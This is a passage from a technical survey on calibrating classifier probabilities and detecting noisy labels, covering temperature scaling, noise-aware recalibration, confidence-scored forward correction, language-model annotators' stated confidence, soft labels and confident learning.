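| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Each output corresponds to a single x, so these gaps are calibration errors, and they average 0.12 over all inputs. The inputs that get 0.79 belong to class 1 only half the time. Logistic regression can represent a model that outputs 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher cross-entropy. Minimising a proper loss within a limited family of models can therefore produce a miscalibrated model even when the family includes a calibrated one.

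Błasiok and colleagues show that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs lowers its expected loss, for any strictly proper loss. If the model is calibrated, the class frequency among inputs with output v is v, so v is the best prediction for those inputs. If it isn't calibrated, replacing each output with the actual frequency lowers the loss. In the example, changing every output between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5, and the rest to 0 or 1, recovers the true probabilities.

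No real network satisfies this condition exactly, so they prove a version for approximate calibration. It allows only smooth adjustments, which change an output v to v + h(v), where h changes by no more than v does, so that nearby outputs move by similar amounts. The post-processing gap is the most that such an adjustment can reduce the expected squared error. They measure calibration by the smooth calibration error, the largest average of (y − v)h(v) over functions h of this kind with values between −1 and 1. Without the smoothness condition, this would be the ECE. In the example where a change of 0.001 raised the ECE from 0 to 0.499, the smooth calibration error rises only to 0.0005.

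The two quantities bound each other:

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

Adding h to the output v changes the squared loss from (y − v)² to (y − v − h)², which reduces it by 2(y − v)h − h² on average. Since h² is never negative, the reduction is at most twice the smooth calibration error, which gives the right-hand side. For the left-hand side, let s be the smooth calibration error and h the function that attains it, and add only s × h to the outputs. This reduces the average loss by 2s² minus s² times the average of h², which is at least s² because h is at most 1 in absolute value.

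If no smooth adjustment can reduce the squared error by more than 0.0004, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. Similarly, for cross-entropy with smooth adjustments to the logits, the largest possible reduction in loss is at least twice the square of the smooth calibration error, so if that reduction is 0.02 nats, the calibration error is at most 0.1.

Large networks may come close to meeting the condition because they can represent such adjustments. A smooth function of the output amounts to a few extra layers, so if adding one would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should find it. Błasiok and colleagues prove this for an idealised procedure that minimises squared error plus a penalty of λ per unit of complexity. If each adjustment adds at most one unit, none can lower the solution's squared error by more than λ, so the smooth calibration error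 is at most √λ. They describe the step from this procedure to ordinary training as informal and speculative.

The condition applies to the loss on new data. A network that has memorised its training set can't reduce its training loss, but a simple adjustment could greatly reduce its test loss. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers that fitted small datasets exactly were poorly calibrated, while models trained on huge datasets are often well calibrated. If the training labels are noisy, the same argument gives calibration with respect to the noisy labels. The condition also doesn't rule out grouping loss, since the model that outputs 0.7 everywhere meets it perfectly.

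### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate a trained network, divides all the logits by one number, called the temperature. The temperature is the value that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out examples. For the cat, dog and fox photograph, a temperature of 2 softens the outputs from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. A temperature below 1 makes the outputs more extreme. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so predictions and accuracy stay the same.

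Mozafari, Gomes and colleagues (2018) show in *Attended Temperature Scaling* that, at the best temperature, the logits of the given labels have the same sum over the held-out examples as the average logits, with each average weighted by the softened output probabilities. Examples that the network classifies correctly pull the temperature down, and misclassified ones push it up. The fitted temperature is therefore unreliable when there are few errors, either because the held-out set is small or because the network is very accurate. A correct prediction with a wrong label counts as an error, so it also pushes the temperature up.

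Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, so it can correct only general overconfidence or underconfidence. In the two-step example above, the best temperature is 1 because the logistic regression already has the best slope, and the average calibration error stays at 0.12. Isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing function to the outputs, would remove this error. Neither method changes how much the true probabilities vary among inputs with the same output.

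With more than two classes, temperature scaling can also change how examples rank by self-confidence. Suppose a network gives one example's label a probability of 0.50 and a single other class the remaining 0.50. It gives another example's label 0.55 and each of nine other classes 0.05. At a temperature of 2, the first label's probability stays at 0.50 and the second's falls to 0.27. A method that sends the lowest-scoring labels for checking first would therefore check these two in the opposite order after scaling.

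More flexible methods use a separate scale for each class or a full matrix of weights. With 100 classes, a full matrix with offsets has 10,100 parameters. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, warn that the extra parameters can overfit small calibration sets. They report that suitable regularisation, which penalises needless departures from a simpler model, controls the overfitting, and that the regularised methods outperform the usual ones. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. Smooth calibration functions did better than binning, and problems with many classes needed methods designed for them. The team ranked the methods by how much each improved a proper loss, because ECE depends too heavily on how it is computed.

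### Fitting the temperature to noisy labels

When the held-out labels are noisy, temperature scaling fits the network's confidence to the noisy posterior. Suppose a two-class network predicts with 0.95 confidence and is right 95% of the time. If 20% of labels flip, its predictions match the observed label only 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). A temperature of 2.4 lowers its confidence to 0.77, which makes it underconfident about the true classes, since it still predicts them correctly 95% of the time.

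Whether this is a mistake depends on the use. Label confidence starts from the noisy posterior, so 0.77 is the right target for checking labels. A temperature can reach this target only on average, because the same temperature turns an output of 0.999 into 0.94, above the limit of 0.8 that 20% flips impose. Fitting outputs of the form 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the softened output, would keep them within the limit but requires knowing the flip rate.

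For predictions, the target is the clean posterior. In a doctoral thesis, Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, describes a noise-aware version of temperature scaling that needs no clean labels. Noise does not affect the network's confidence, only its measured accuracy. Under symmetric noise, a prediction matches the observed label if it is right and the label is unchanged, or if it is wrong and the label happens to flip to the predicted class. For K classes and flip rate ε, the measured accuracy in a bin is therefore

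(1 − ε) × true accuracy + (ε/(K − 1)) × (1 − true accuracy).

Solving this equation gives the true accuracy, and the method picks the temperature that brings confidence closest to it across the bins. For other class-conditional noise, the method counts how often each prediction occurs with each observed label and multiplies the table of counts by the inverse of the transition matrix. It only has to estimate how many labels in each bin are wrong on average, which is much easier than identifying the wrong ones.

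Penso tested it on medical images with 20% of the held-out labels flipped. The table gives the adaptive ECE, in per cent, on clean test labels for a 50-layer network trained on clean data, with the flip rate known.

| Dataset | No recalibration | Ordinary, noisy labels | Noise-aware, noisy labels | Ordinary, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Skin lesions | 3.5 | 18.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
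| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 13.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Ordinary temperature scaling on noisy labels was worse than no scaling in all three cases, and the error was about as large as the formula predicts. On the skin lesions, which have seven classes, the network was right 91% of the time, so its predictions should match noisy labels about 73% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 73% puts it 18 points below its accuracy.

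In a more realistic test, Penso also trained the networks on noisy labels and estimated the transition matrix during training. With 10% noise on the skin lesions, the noise-aware method had an error of 2.8%, compared with 8.1% for the ordinary one. But it failed on the chest X-rays, where more than 60% of images belong to the "no finding" class. At 5% noise, its error was 12.8%, compared with 5.9% for ordinary temperature scaling. Its error was 4.3% with the true matrix, so the failure came from the estimate. The method also assumes that, for a given true class, label errors are unrelated to the network's prediction. Blurred images that confuse both the annotators and the network break this assumption.

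### Majority votes as a calibration target

Combining several annotators' labels by majority vote reduces errors, but it can make calibration worse when inputs are ambiguous. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a dataset with two clear clusters of points and one ambiguous cluster. In the ambiguous cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another, so the majority vote always gives the first class. Fitting a temperature to the majority labels gave 0.62, which made the network more confident. Its ECE against those labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but its ECE against labels drawn from the annotators' distribution rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

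The remedy needs only one randomly chosen annotation per example, which worked as well as the full distribution of annotations on all four benchmarks tested. This follows from properness, since single labels drawn from a distribution have the same expected loss as the distribution itself, whereas a majority vote discards the minority answers before the loss is computed. Raw crowd labels can therefore be a better calibration set than the same labels after voting if the goal is to match what annotators would choose.

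The effect of fitting a temperature to single labels depends on the task. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to single hard labels with temperatures fitted to the answers of about 50 people per image or 100 people per sentence pair. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, fitting to the full set of answers gave a temperature about 1.3 times as high, and squared error differed by at most 0.003. For models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the temperature was 2.2 to 3.5 times as high, and squared error differed by 0.079 on average. Some of these language models were right only about half the time on three classes, so the largest gaps may partly reflect poor models. Isotonic regression gave similar results, so the problem comes more from the labels than from the calibration method.

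### How well calibrated current networks are

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were much more overconfident than older, smaller ones, and proposed temperature scaling as a remedy. In 2021 Minderer and colleagues found that newer image models, especially transformers, were better calibrated.

Some newer models err in the opposite direction. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image classifiers on ImageNet and found that the three most recent designs were underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly but had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, removed much of ConvNeXt's miscalibration, reducing its ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

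These gains did not carry over to different inputs. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images, for instance with blur or noise, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which made the underconfident models look better calibrated. Temperature scaling had removed that underconfidence, and for a model called EVA it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation, so results on web photographs are a poor guide to other data.

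*Rethinking Early Stopping*, by Berta and colleagues, cites recent work showing that well-calibrated pretrained models tend to lose their calibration when they are fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular task. People who fine-tune on noisy labels therefore can't rely on the calibration reported for the original model.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that neural networks still have significant calibration errors, usually towards overconfidence. It reports that larger language models judge their own answers better, but that their calibration is worse on complex or unfamiliar tasks. It also cites a finding that, in models trained with human feedback, the confidence a model states in words can be more reliable than its output probabilities.

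Nearly all of the image results are for the class with the highest output, on clean test labels. Even an ECE of 0.016 is large compared with some of the outputs that matter for label checking. In the earlier ten-class example, a label was more likely right than wrong if its output was above 0.043, and top-label ECE does not measure errors in outputs that small.

### Softmax and weak evidence

Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels*, argue that softmax makes networks overconfident when labels are noisy, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. They compare two images in a four-class example where the second class is "cat". The first has logits (0, 2, 0, 0) and the second has logits (−2, 0, −2, −2), so softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.71 for both. They interpret the first image as having clear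 features of a cat, and the second as merely looking even less like the other three classes. A wrong "cat" label on the second image could therefore get the same probability as a correct one on the first.

Their remedy adds a constant γ to each exponential before dividing by the sum. With γ = 1, the probability of "cat" is 0.58 for the first image and 0.37 for the second. They also change the training loss so that the network learns large logits for the given label and small ones for the others. They select examples that are probably clean by the difference between logits instead of by the loss. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, the full method was much less overconfident than DivideMix and slightly more accurate, at 95.2% against 94.4%. On CIFAR-100 with 80% noise, its accuracy was 63.0% against 59.6% for DivideMix.

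The argument is right that softmax discards information, but this is probably not the main cause of overconfidence. Softmax can produce any set of positive class probabilities, so a network can be calibrated even though softmax ignores the common level of the logits. Ordinary cross-entropy also ignores that level, so training gives it no fixed meaning, and a low level doesn't necessarily mean the evidence is weak. Zong and colleagues changed the output function, the loss and the selection rule together, so we can't tell from their accuracy gains how much the constant contributed.

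*CalArena*, a benchmark by Berta and colleagues, tests this more directly by recalibrating image classifiers from either the raw logits or the logarithms of the softmax outputs, which no longer contain the common level. Using the logarithms was never significantly worse. Temperature scaling must give the same result either way, because it depends only on differences between logits. Methods that scale each class separately could have used the common level, but they did not benefit significantly from it.

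The common level may be more useful for inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a room in a collection of clothing images. Softmax has to divide a total probability of 1 among the classes even when none of them fits. Zong and colleagues say the problem does not appear on clean data in which every input belongs to a known class. The clean posterior is undefined for an input outside all the classes, so no calibration method can bring the output closer to it. Any label on such an input is wrong, however high its self-confidence.

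## Confidence supplied by the model that assigned the labels

Output probabilities are best justified as confidence scores when a model trained elsewhere labels a dataset and each label keeps the probability that the model gave it. The label depends only on the input x, so it adds no further evidence about the true class. The probability that the label is correct is therefore the clean posterior of the assigned class, and the fourth premise holds. The model has not trained on the labels it assigns, so it can't have memorised them. Each label is also the class to which the model gave the highest probability, which is the case that top-label calibration measures. The model's output may still not be close to the clean posterior on the new data.

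### The confidence-scored noise model

Berthon and colleagues assume that every training example consists of an input x, an observed label ỹ and a label confidence r. They call this confidence-scored instance-dependent noise. The single number r can't determine T(x) without further assumptions.

For the observed label k, Bayes' rule gives the diagonal entry of T(x):

T_kk(x) = r β_k(x), where β_k(x) = η̃_k(x) / η_k(x).

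For each class other than the example's label, Berthon and colleagues use the average of the diagonal estimates from examples labelled with that class, because the score gives no information about how often labellers recognise that class at this input.

They fill in the remaining entries with T_ij(x) = α_ij (1 − T_ii(x)), where α_ij is the share of class i's errors that go to class j. They assume that this share is the same for every input, so the input affects only how often errors happen. For example, if only the tail distinguishes two similar bird species, annotators make more mistakes when the photograph hides the tail, but under this assumption the same share of those mistakes goes to the similar species.

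This is less plausible when a model assigns the labels, because its errors tend to follow features of the input, as in the 3D scans that Ren studied. A model might mistake a chair's thin legs for a railing and its flat back for a wall, so which wrong label it assigns would also depend on the input.

Estimating α requires anchor points, such as photographs that are certainly cats. For these, a network trained on our annotators' labels should output 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", so α for cat to dog is 0.4/(1 − 0.6) = 1. The published formula also multiplies the 0.6 by r, which is 1 for anchors labelled "cat" and 0 for those labelled "dog". If the 40% labelled "dog" stay in the average, the 0.6 falls to 0.36 and α to 0.63, so the row of T no longer sums to 1. The anchors should therefore include only correctly labelled inputs.

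### Instance-level forward correction

The training method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the observed labels with ordinary cross-entropy. Its outputs estimate the noisy posterior.
2. Estimate the shares α from the anchor points.
3. Set β to 1 for every example, so that the first estimate of T_kk(x) is r itself.
4. Fill in T(x) for each example and train a second network, the classifier, for one epoch with the forward-corrected loss.
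5. Set β to the first network's output for the observed label divided by the classifier's output for it, and return to step 4.

The ambiguous photograph labelled "dog" has an r of 0.63 and a noisy posterior of 0.57. In the first epoch, the estimate of T for dogs labelled "dog" is 0.63. If the classifier then outputs 0.45 for "dog", β becomes 1.27 and the estimate rises to 0.80. Once the classifier reaches the clean posterior of 0.40, β is 1.425 and the estimate is the correct 0.90. The formula can also give estimates above 1, such as 1.20 for an output of 0.30, so an implementation has to cap them.

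The averages for the other classes and the shares α complete the matrix. Our annotators err at the same rates on every photograph, so these averages are exact and the method recovers the whole matrix. If the error rates vary, the score corrects only one row. Suppose the photograph is so blurred that annotators would call a cat a dog 70% of the time instead of 40%. The noisy posterior for "dog" is then 0.72, and the label is correct with probability 0.50. The method still gets the dog row right but uses the 40% average for cats, so its corrected loss treats the label as correct with probability 0.36/0.57 = 0.63, although the score supplied with the example was 0.50.

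In the setting that motivates the method, a network labels each example with its most probable class. Since x then determines the label, the noisy posterior for that label is 1, and every row of the true T(x) has a 1 in the same column. Forward correction with this matrix gives the recorded label probability 1 whatever the classifier outputs, so the loss is always zero and the classifier learns nothing.

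The five steps avoid this only because they fill in the other rows from averages. Suppose the annotating network gives "cat" 0.5 and labels the photograph "cat". With exact posteriors, r is 0.5, β is 1/0.5 = 2 and the diagonal estimate is 1. The same happens for every example, so the class averages are also 1, the estimated matrix is the identity, and the method reduces to plain cross-entropy on the assigned labels. Any benefit must come from inexact estimates, such as those in the early epochs, when β is near 1. The diagonal entry is then close to r, and a label with a low score affects the classifier less. This may be a sensible way to weight examples, but the theory behind the correction doesn't explain it.

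### What the experiments show

Berthon and colleagues compared their method with four others that use no confidence scores. These were forward correction with a single T, mean absolute error, generalised cross-entropy, and co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each selects low-loss examples for the other.

Their synthetic data has three classes arranged in concentric circles. The chance of a wrong label is zero directly below the centre and rises to a maximum directly above it. Over five runs, every method did well under light noise, Co-teaching and the new method did best under moderate noise, and only the new method kept its accuracy under heavy noise. Where the circles don't overlap, a point's position determines its class, so r as defined is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A score that varies smoothly with direction would instead be the labeller's accuracy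 at that point, T_kk(x).

For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they trained a network on a small correctly labelled subset and adjusted its confidence by temperature scaling on a small validation set. The network then labelled the other images, and its highest output for each image was used as the confidence score. With 25% of the labels wrong, the new method outperformed the others on SVHN, while all the methods did well on CIFAR-10. With 45% wrong, it outperformed them on both datasets.

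This setup imitates automatic annotation reasonably well, but under favourable conditions, because the annotating network learned from correct labels and its calibration data came from the same dataset as the images it labelled. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of the scores from that of the algorithm, because none of the competing methods used the scores. Multiplying each example's loss by its score would have been a natural baseline.

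In a robustness test on the circles, Berthon and colleagues added zero-mean random noise to the scores, with a standard deviation of up to 0.6, and clipped the results to between 0 and 1. Accuracy held up well even when many labels were wrong. Errors of this kind largely cancel in the class averages, but clipping biases the scores towards the middle. For example, a score of 0.95 falls to about 0.75 on average when the standard deviation is 0.6.

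Networks are more often overconfident on a whole group of inputs. If an annotating model is right on 70 of 100 blurred images but gives all of them a score of 0.95, the training method accounts for about 5 wrong labels when there are 30. We can learn little from the test about confidence errors like these, which are all overestimates.

### The Clothing1M result

No network assigned the labels in Clothing1M, so Berthon and colleagues trained a separate network on the curated labels and used the probability it gave each noisy label as the confidence score. Test accuracy was 73.35% with their method, 70.11% with co-teaching and 60.62% with ordinary forward correction.

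A network trained on correct labels estimates the clean posterior, which differs from r here because the labels come from the sellers' text, which contains information that the photograph lacks. With 14 classes and 38% symmetric noise, a label with a clean posterior of 0.20 would be correct with probability 0.84. Using 0.20 in place of r would also give a diagonal estimate of 0.15 instead of 0.62. The result therefore shows that a clean-trained network's probabilities for the labels can help training, but it does not show that the noise model is right.

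The scores also carried information from about 50,000 curated labels into the training. Berthon and colleagues don't mention giving those labels to the competing methods. In their published code, *Instance-Level Forward Correction* (Berthon, Han and colleagues, 2021), the example command for training the competitors has no option for curated labels. The example commands also set 60 epochs and a limit of 2,000 for the new method, but 10 epochs and a limit of 6,000 for the others. If the limit caps the number of batches per epoch, the new method trained on twice as many batches.

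The earlier forward-correction experiments reached 75.2% with the curated labels alone and 69.8% with forward correction on the noisy ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the new method's, because the earlier experiments used a 50-layer network and the example command for the new method uses an 18-layer one. Still, a fair test of the scores would have to include a network trained only on the curated labels, and the advantage over forward correction may come as much from the set-up as from the method.

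### Language models as annotators

Much automatic annotation now uses language models, for which the theoretical argument is weaker. A language model is first trained to minimise cross-entropy on the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. Its outputs estimate how a text continues, not whether a sentence counts as hate speech under a particular research team's definition. Later training to follow instructions or please users changes the outputs again. The first three premises therefore give no assurance about the labelling task. The fourth still holds because the model receives only the text, so whether its probabilities can serve as confidence depends on how well they match the right answers in practice.

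If each category has a one-token name, the model's outputs for those tokens give a probability for each category. Longer names may share a first token, as "card_arrived" and "card_declined" do. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) arranges such names in a tree and computes each label's probability by running the model several times along the branches. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) avoids the problem by numbering the classes and asking the model for the number. Items whose highest probability falls below a threshold go to human annotators.

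Many commercial models don't return these probabilities, so researchers ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, got no usable token probabilities from any of the 19 language models they tested through online services. They gave the models 18 social science labelling tasks, totalling 7,977 texts, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. They also tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that chooses from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each. The table gives medians over the 15 tasks used for the main comparison.

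| Model | Calibration error | Accuracy when confidence is at least 0.9 | Share of texts with that confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 95% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 94% | 10% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 82% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 64% | 86% |

How often a label with a stated confidence of 0.9 is correct thus depends heavily on the model. Fable 5.1 assigns that confidence to about a fifth of the texts and is nearly always right about them, while Luna assigns it to most texts and is wrong on more than a third of those. Overall accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, since Sol and Sonnet 5 choose the right category about equally often on many of the tasks.

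Good calibration on one task also doesn't guarantee it on another. Jev had a calibration error of only 0.063 at identifying features of Indian English. When it rated empathy in conversations between people supporting each other, it gave 78% of the texts a confidence of at least 0.9, but was right on only 38% of these, compared with 37% of all the texts. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking the confidence on a small set of human labels for each new task. They compare every answer with one agreed label. Trained annotators often disagree on such questions, so part of the measured error may come from ambiguous texts.

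The confidence can still help decide which labels to recheck. Keeping Jev's label when its confidence was at least 0.8 and passing the other texts to Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a median accuracy of 67.4% at 56% of the cost of using Gemini alone, which reached 67.8%. This method requires only that less confident answers are wrong more often.

### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, compared several kinds of confidence. Eight language models rated texts from 0 to 100 on 14 qualities, such as politeness and formality, and a rating counted as correct if it was close enough to the human one. For the four models that ran locally, with seven to nine billion parameters, the calibration error of stated confidence was between 0.43 and 0.54. The average probability of the tokens in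 the rating was better calibrated, with errors between 0.18 and 0.23. When the models were asked whether their own ratings were true, the probability they gave to "True" had errors between 0.36 and 0.69. Agreement among repeated answers was no better calibrated than stated confidence for most models.

Token probabilities don't always have such an advantage. On multiple-choice questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities, but the two were about equal in English. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about which is better and shows that the ranking can depend on the measurement method, even when the answers are the same.

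Wang and colleagues also tried to correct the models' confidence with 1,000 human-rated examples per dataset. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, reduced the calibration error to 0.04 or less. They prefer temperature scaling because Platt scaling squeezes the scores into a narrow range around the average accuracy. But Platt scaling did better in their own results on the Brier score, which here is the average squared gap between the confidence and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. Most models scored about 0.25 after temperature scaling, which is what a constant confidence of 0.5 would get, while Platt scaling brought the score to between 0.13 and 0.22. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so it can't correct a model that is confident and usually wrong. The narrow range after Platt scaling suggests that the original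 scores contained little information to preserve.

Discarding labels with low confidence can make later estimates worse. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano judge whether about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US central bank's rate-setting committee favoured tighter or looser policy, and related the results to inflation. Human labels gave a slope of 0.086. The model's labels gave 0.048, and keeping only those with a confidence above 90 gave 0.026. They blame miscalibration, but the filter also changes which sentences remain, so it could shift the slope even if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

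Agreement between models is not a safe substitute for a confidence score. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, had language models label the relationship between words in a sentence. About half of the labels were wrong, error rates differed widely between classes, and three models had similar patterns of confusion between classes. If models share their mistakes, agreement between two of them is much weaker evidence for a label than agreement between two independent people.

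### Training on soft labels

An annotating model produces a probability for every class, but the confidence-scored noise model keeps only one of them. *Learning with Confidence* (de Vries and Thierens, 2024) identifies this as a limitation of methods that rely on a single score. The alternative is to train on a soft label, the full vector of probabilities, instead of a single class.

Cross-entropy extends to soft labels by weighting the loss for each class by that class's probability in the label. Because the loss is strictly proper, the output that minimizes it for an input is the soft label. If the annotating model gives the ambiguous photograph (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and these are the true probabilities, the new network learns the clean posterior without a transition matrix. If the annotating model records only its first choice, every such photograph gets the label "cat" and the loss is minimized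 when the output for "cat" is 1.

de Vries and Thierens tested soft labels in a simulation with two overlapping clouds of points, in which they estimated the centre of each cloud. Exact class probabilities gave better estimates than the true classes at every sample size, with the largest gain for small samples and rare classes. They then added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the probabilities, cut off at 0 and 1, while leaving the hard labels correct. With enough data, the hard labels now did better, especially when one class was rare. The cut-off probably explains much of this, because it turns a probability of 0.01 into 0.045 on average, and more data doesn't remove a bias.

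Soft labels usually improve the probabilities more than the decisions. On a difficult subset of CIFAR-10 for which many people had labelled each image, *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports accuracies of 78.1% with soft labels and 78.5% with hard ones, a difference within the noise. The predicted probabilities diverged from the human answers by 0.41 with soft labels and 0.60 with hard ones. Training with soft labels could also run longer before the validation loss began to rise. The soft labels came from people, so the result doesn't depend on a model's calibration.

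When a language model assigns the labels, the training target may be wrong. Wang and colleagues turned each GPT-5-nano rating into a soft label by giving its stated confidence to the chosen class and sharing the rest equally among the others. On an 11-point scale, a rating with 70% confidence thus gives 3% to each of the other ten points, however far it is from the chosen one. They trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on these labels. Its average calibration error over nine datasets was 0.23, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5-nano's stated confidence.

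An error of 0.23 is still large, and on hate speech it was 0.47. The improvement can't come from the confidence values alone, because a student that reproduced them exactly would be just as overconfident. It probably comes from texts that BERT represents similarly but that received different ratings, which train it toward conflicting outputs. The comparison was with GPT-5-nano rather than a BERT model trained on hard labels, so it doesn't show how much the soft labels contributed.

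Hard labels from a language model can make a classifier overconfident in its mistakes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares classifiers trained to detect hate speech on TikTok with labels from people or from one of two language models. Their average confidence on wrong predictions was 0.63 to 0.70 with human labels and 0.69 to 0.80 with language-model labels. With language-model labels, up to 39% of errors had a confidence above 0.90. This is likely because a language model labels similar texts more consistently than a group of people does, so the classifier sees less disagreement, even where the labels are consistently wrong.

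### Using the probabilities without trusting them

For some purposes, a small sample of human labels makes calibration unnecessary. *Beyond Hard Labels* considers researchers who want to know how the frequency of a category varies, for example between news outlets, and who can afford human labels for only some of the texts. Let g be the model's probability that a text belongs to the category, and let π be the chance that a person labels it. Each text that nobody checks keeps the value g, and each checked text gets

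g + (Y − g)/π,

where Y is 1 if the person chose the category and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model gives 0.8 to a text that does not belong to the category, and people check one text in ten, chosen at random. The estimate for that text is 0.8 if nobody checks it and 0.8 − 0.8/0.1 = −7.2 if somebody does. Its average over the random choice is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 7.2 = 0, which is correct. The average is correct for any model probabilities g, so bad probabilities make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

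*Beyond Hard Labels*, by Wang and Li, tested three language models on three datasets. Without human correction, regressions on the full probabilities were more accurate than regressions on hard labels in only five of nine comparisons. With correction, they were more accurate in all nine, with errors 3% to 21% lower. The clearest case was Qwen3-32B, which judged whether news sentences were factual or opinionated. Before correction, the average error in the regression coefficients was 16.8 percentage points with probabilities and 12.3 with hard labels. After correction, the errors were 9.8 and 12.4. The human labels alone also gave an error of 12.4, so the corrected hard labels were no improvement over them.

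The probabilities helped because they contained information about human judgements that the chosen category did not. Five people had labelled each news sentence. Among sentences that a model labelled factual, a higher probability was associated with more human votes for "factual". The same was true of sentences expressing the writer's opinion, but not of the mixed category. The correction improves only estimates of totals and trends across many texts. It doesn't improve the confidence in any single label, and if the human labels share a systematic error, the corrected estimate has it too.

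## Finding wrong labels with a network trained on them

Most datasets don't include the labeller's probabilities, so people usually look for errors by training a network on the given labels and checking where it disagrees with them. Finding errors only requires ranking labels by how likely they are to be correct, so the network's outputs can be useful even though they aren't the probabilities that the labels are correct. An ideal network's outputs rank labels correctly under symmetric noise, but not always under other kinds, and real networks introduce further errors.

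### Scores for a single label

Small-loss selection, the simplest method, keeps the examples with the lowest training loss, which under cross-entropy are those with the highest self-confidence. For example, a loss below 0.5 means a self-confidence above about 0.61. Small-loss selection and methods that set a threshold on self-confidence can therefore differ only in the cutoff they use and when during training they measure the loss or self-confidence.

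How well a network's loss identifies wrong labels depends heavily on when in training it is measured. Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 after replacing various shares of the labels with random ones. While the learning rate (the size of each training step) was high, the average loss was higher when more labels had been replaced. After they cut the rate to a hundredth of its starting value, the loss fell almost to zero even with 90% of labels replaced, leaving very little difference in loss for picking out the wrong labels.

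Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, compare three common scores, for all of which a low value marks a suspicious label:

- Self-confidence is the output for the given label, p_ỹ.
- Normalised margin is p_ỹ minus the largest output for any other class.
- Confidence-weighted entropy is p_ỹ divided by the entropy of the outputs, scaled so that uniform outputs have an entropy of 1.

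The scores can disagree. Here are four possible outputs for a photograph labelled "cat":

| Cat | Dog | Fox | Self-confidence | Normalised margin | Confidence-weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.45 | 0.06 |

The margin is lowest in the third row, where the network gives "dog" a probability close to 1. Confidence-weighted entropy is lowest in the fourth, where the network gives "dog" and "fox" similar probabilities. Dividing by a small entropy raises the score, so confidence-weighted entropy treats a label as less suspicious when the network strongly predicts another class than when the image is ambiguous, which seems the wrong way round for finding errors.

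With two classes, all three scores rank examples in the same order, because each rises with self-confidence. Dang and colleagues got identical test accuracies from the three scores on a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

### Confident learning

A single threshold for every class works badly if the network is more confident about some classes than about others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, take a separate threshold for each class from the outputs themselves. Their method, which they released as the software package cleanlab, has five steps:

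1. Score every example with a network that did not train on it, by cross-fitting with four parts.
2. For each class, average the output for that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count each example under the class whose output reaches its threshold. If several do, use the one with the highest output. If none does, leave the example out.
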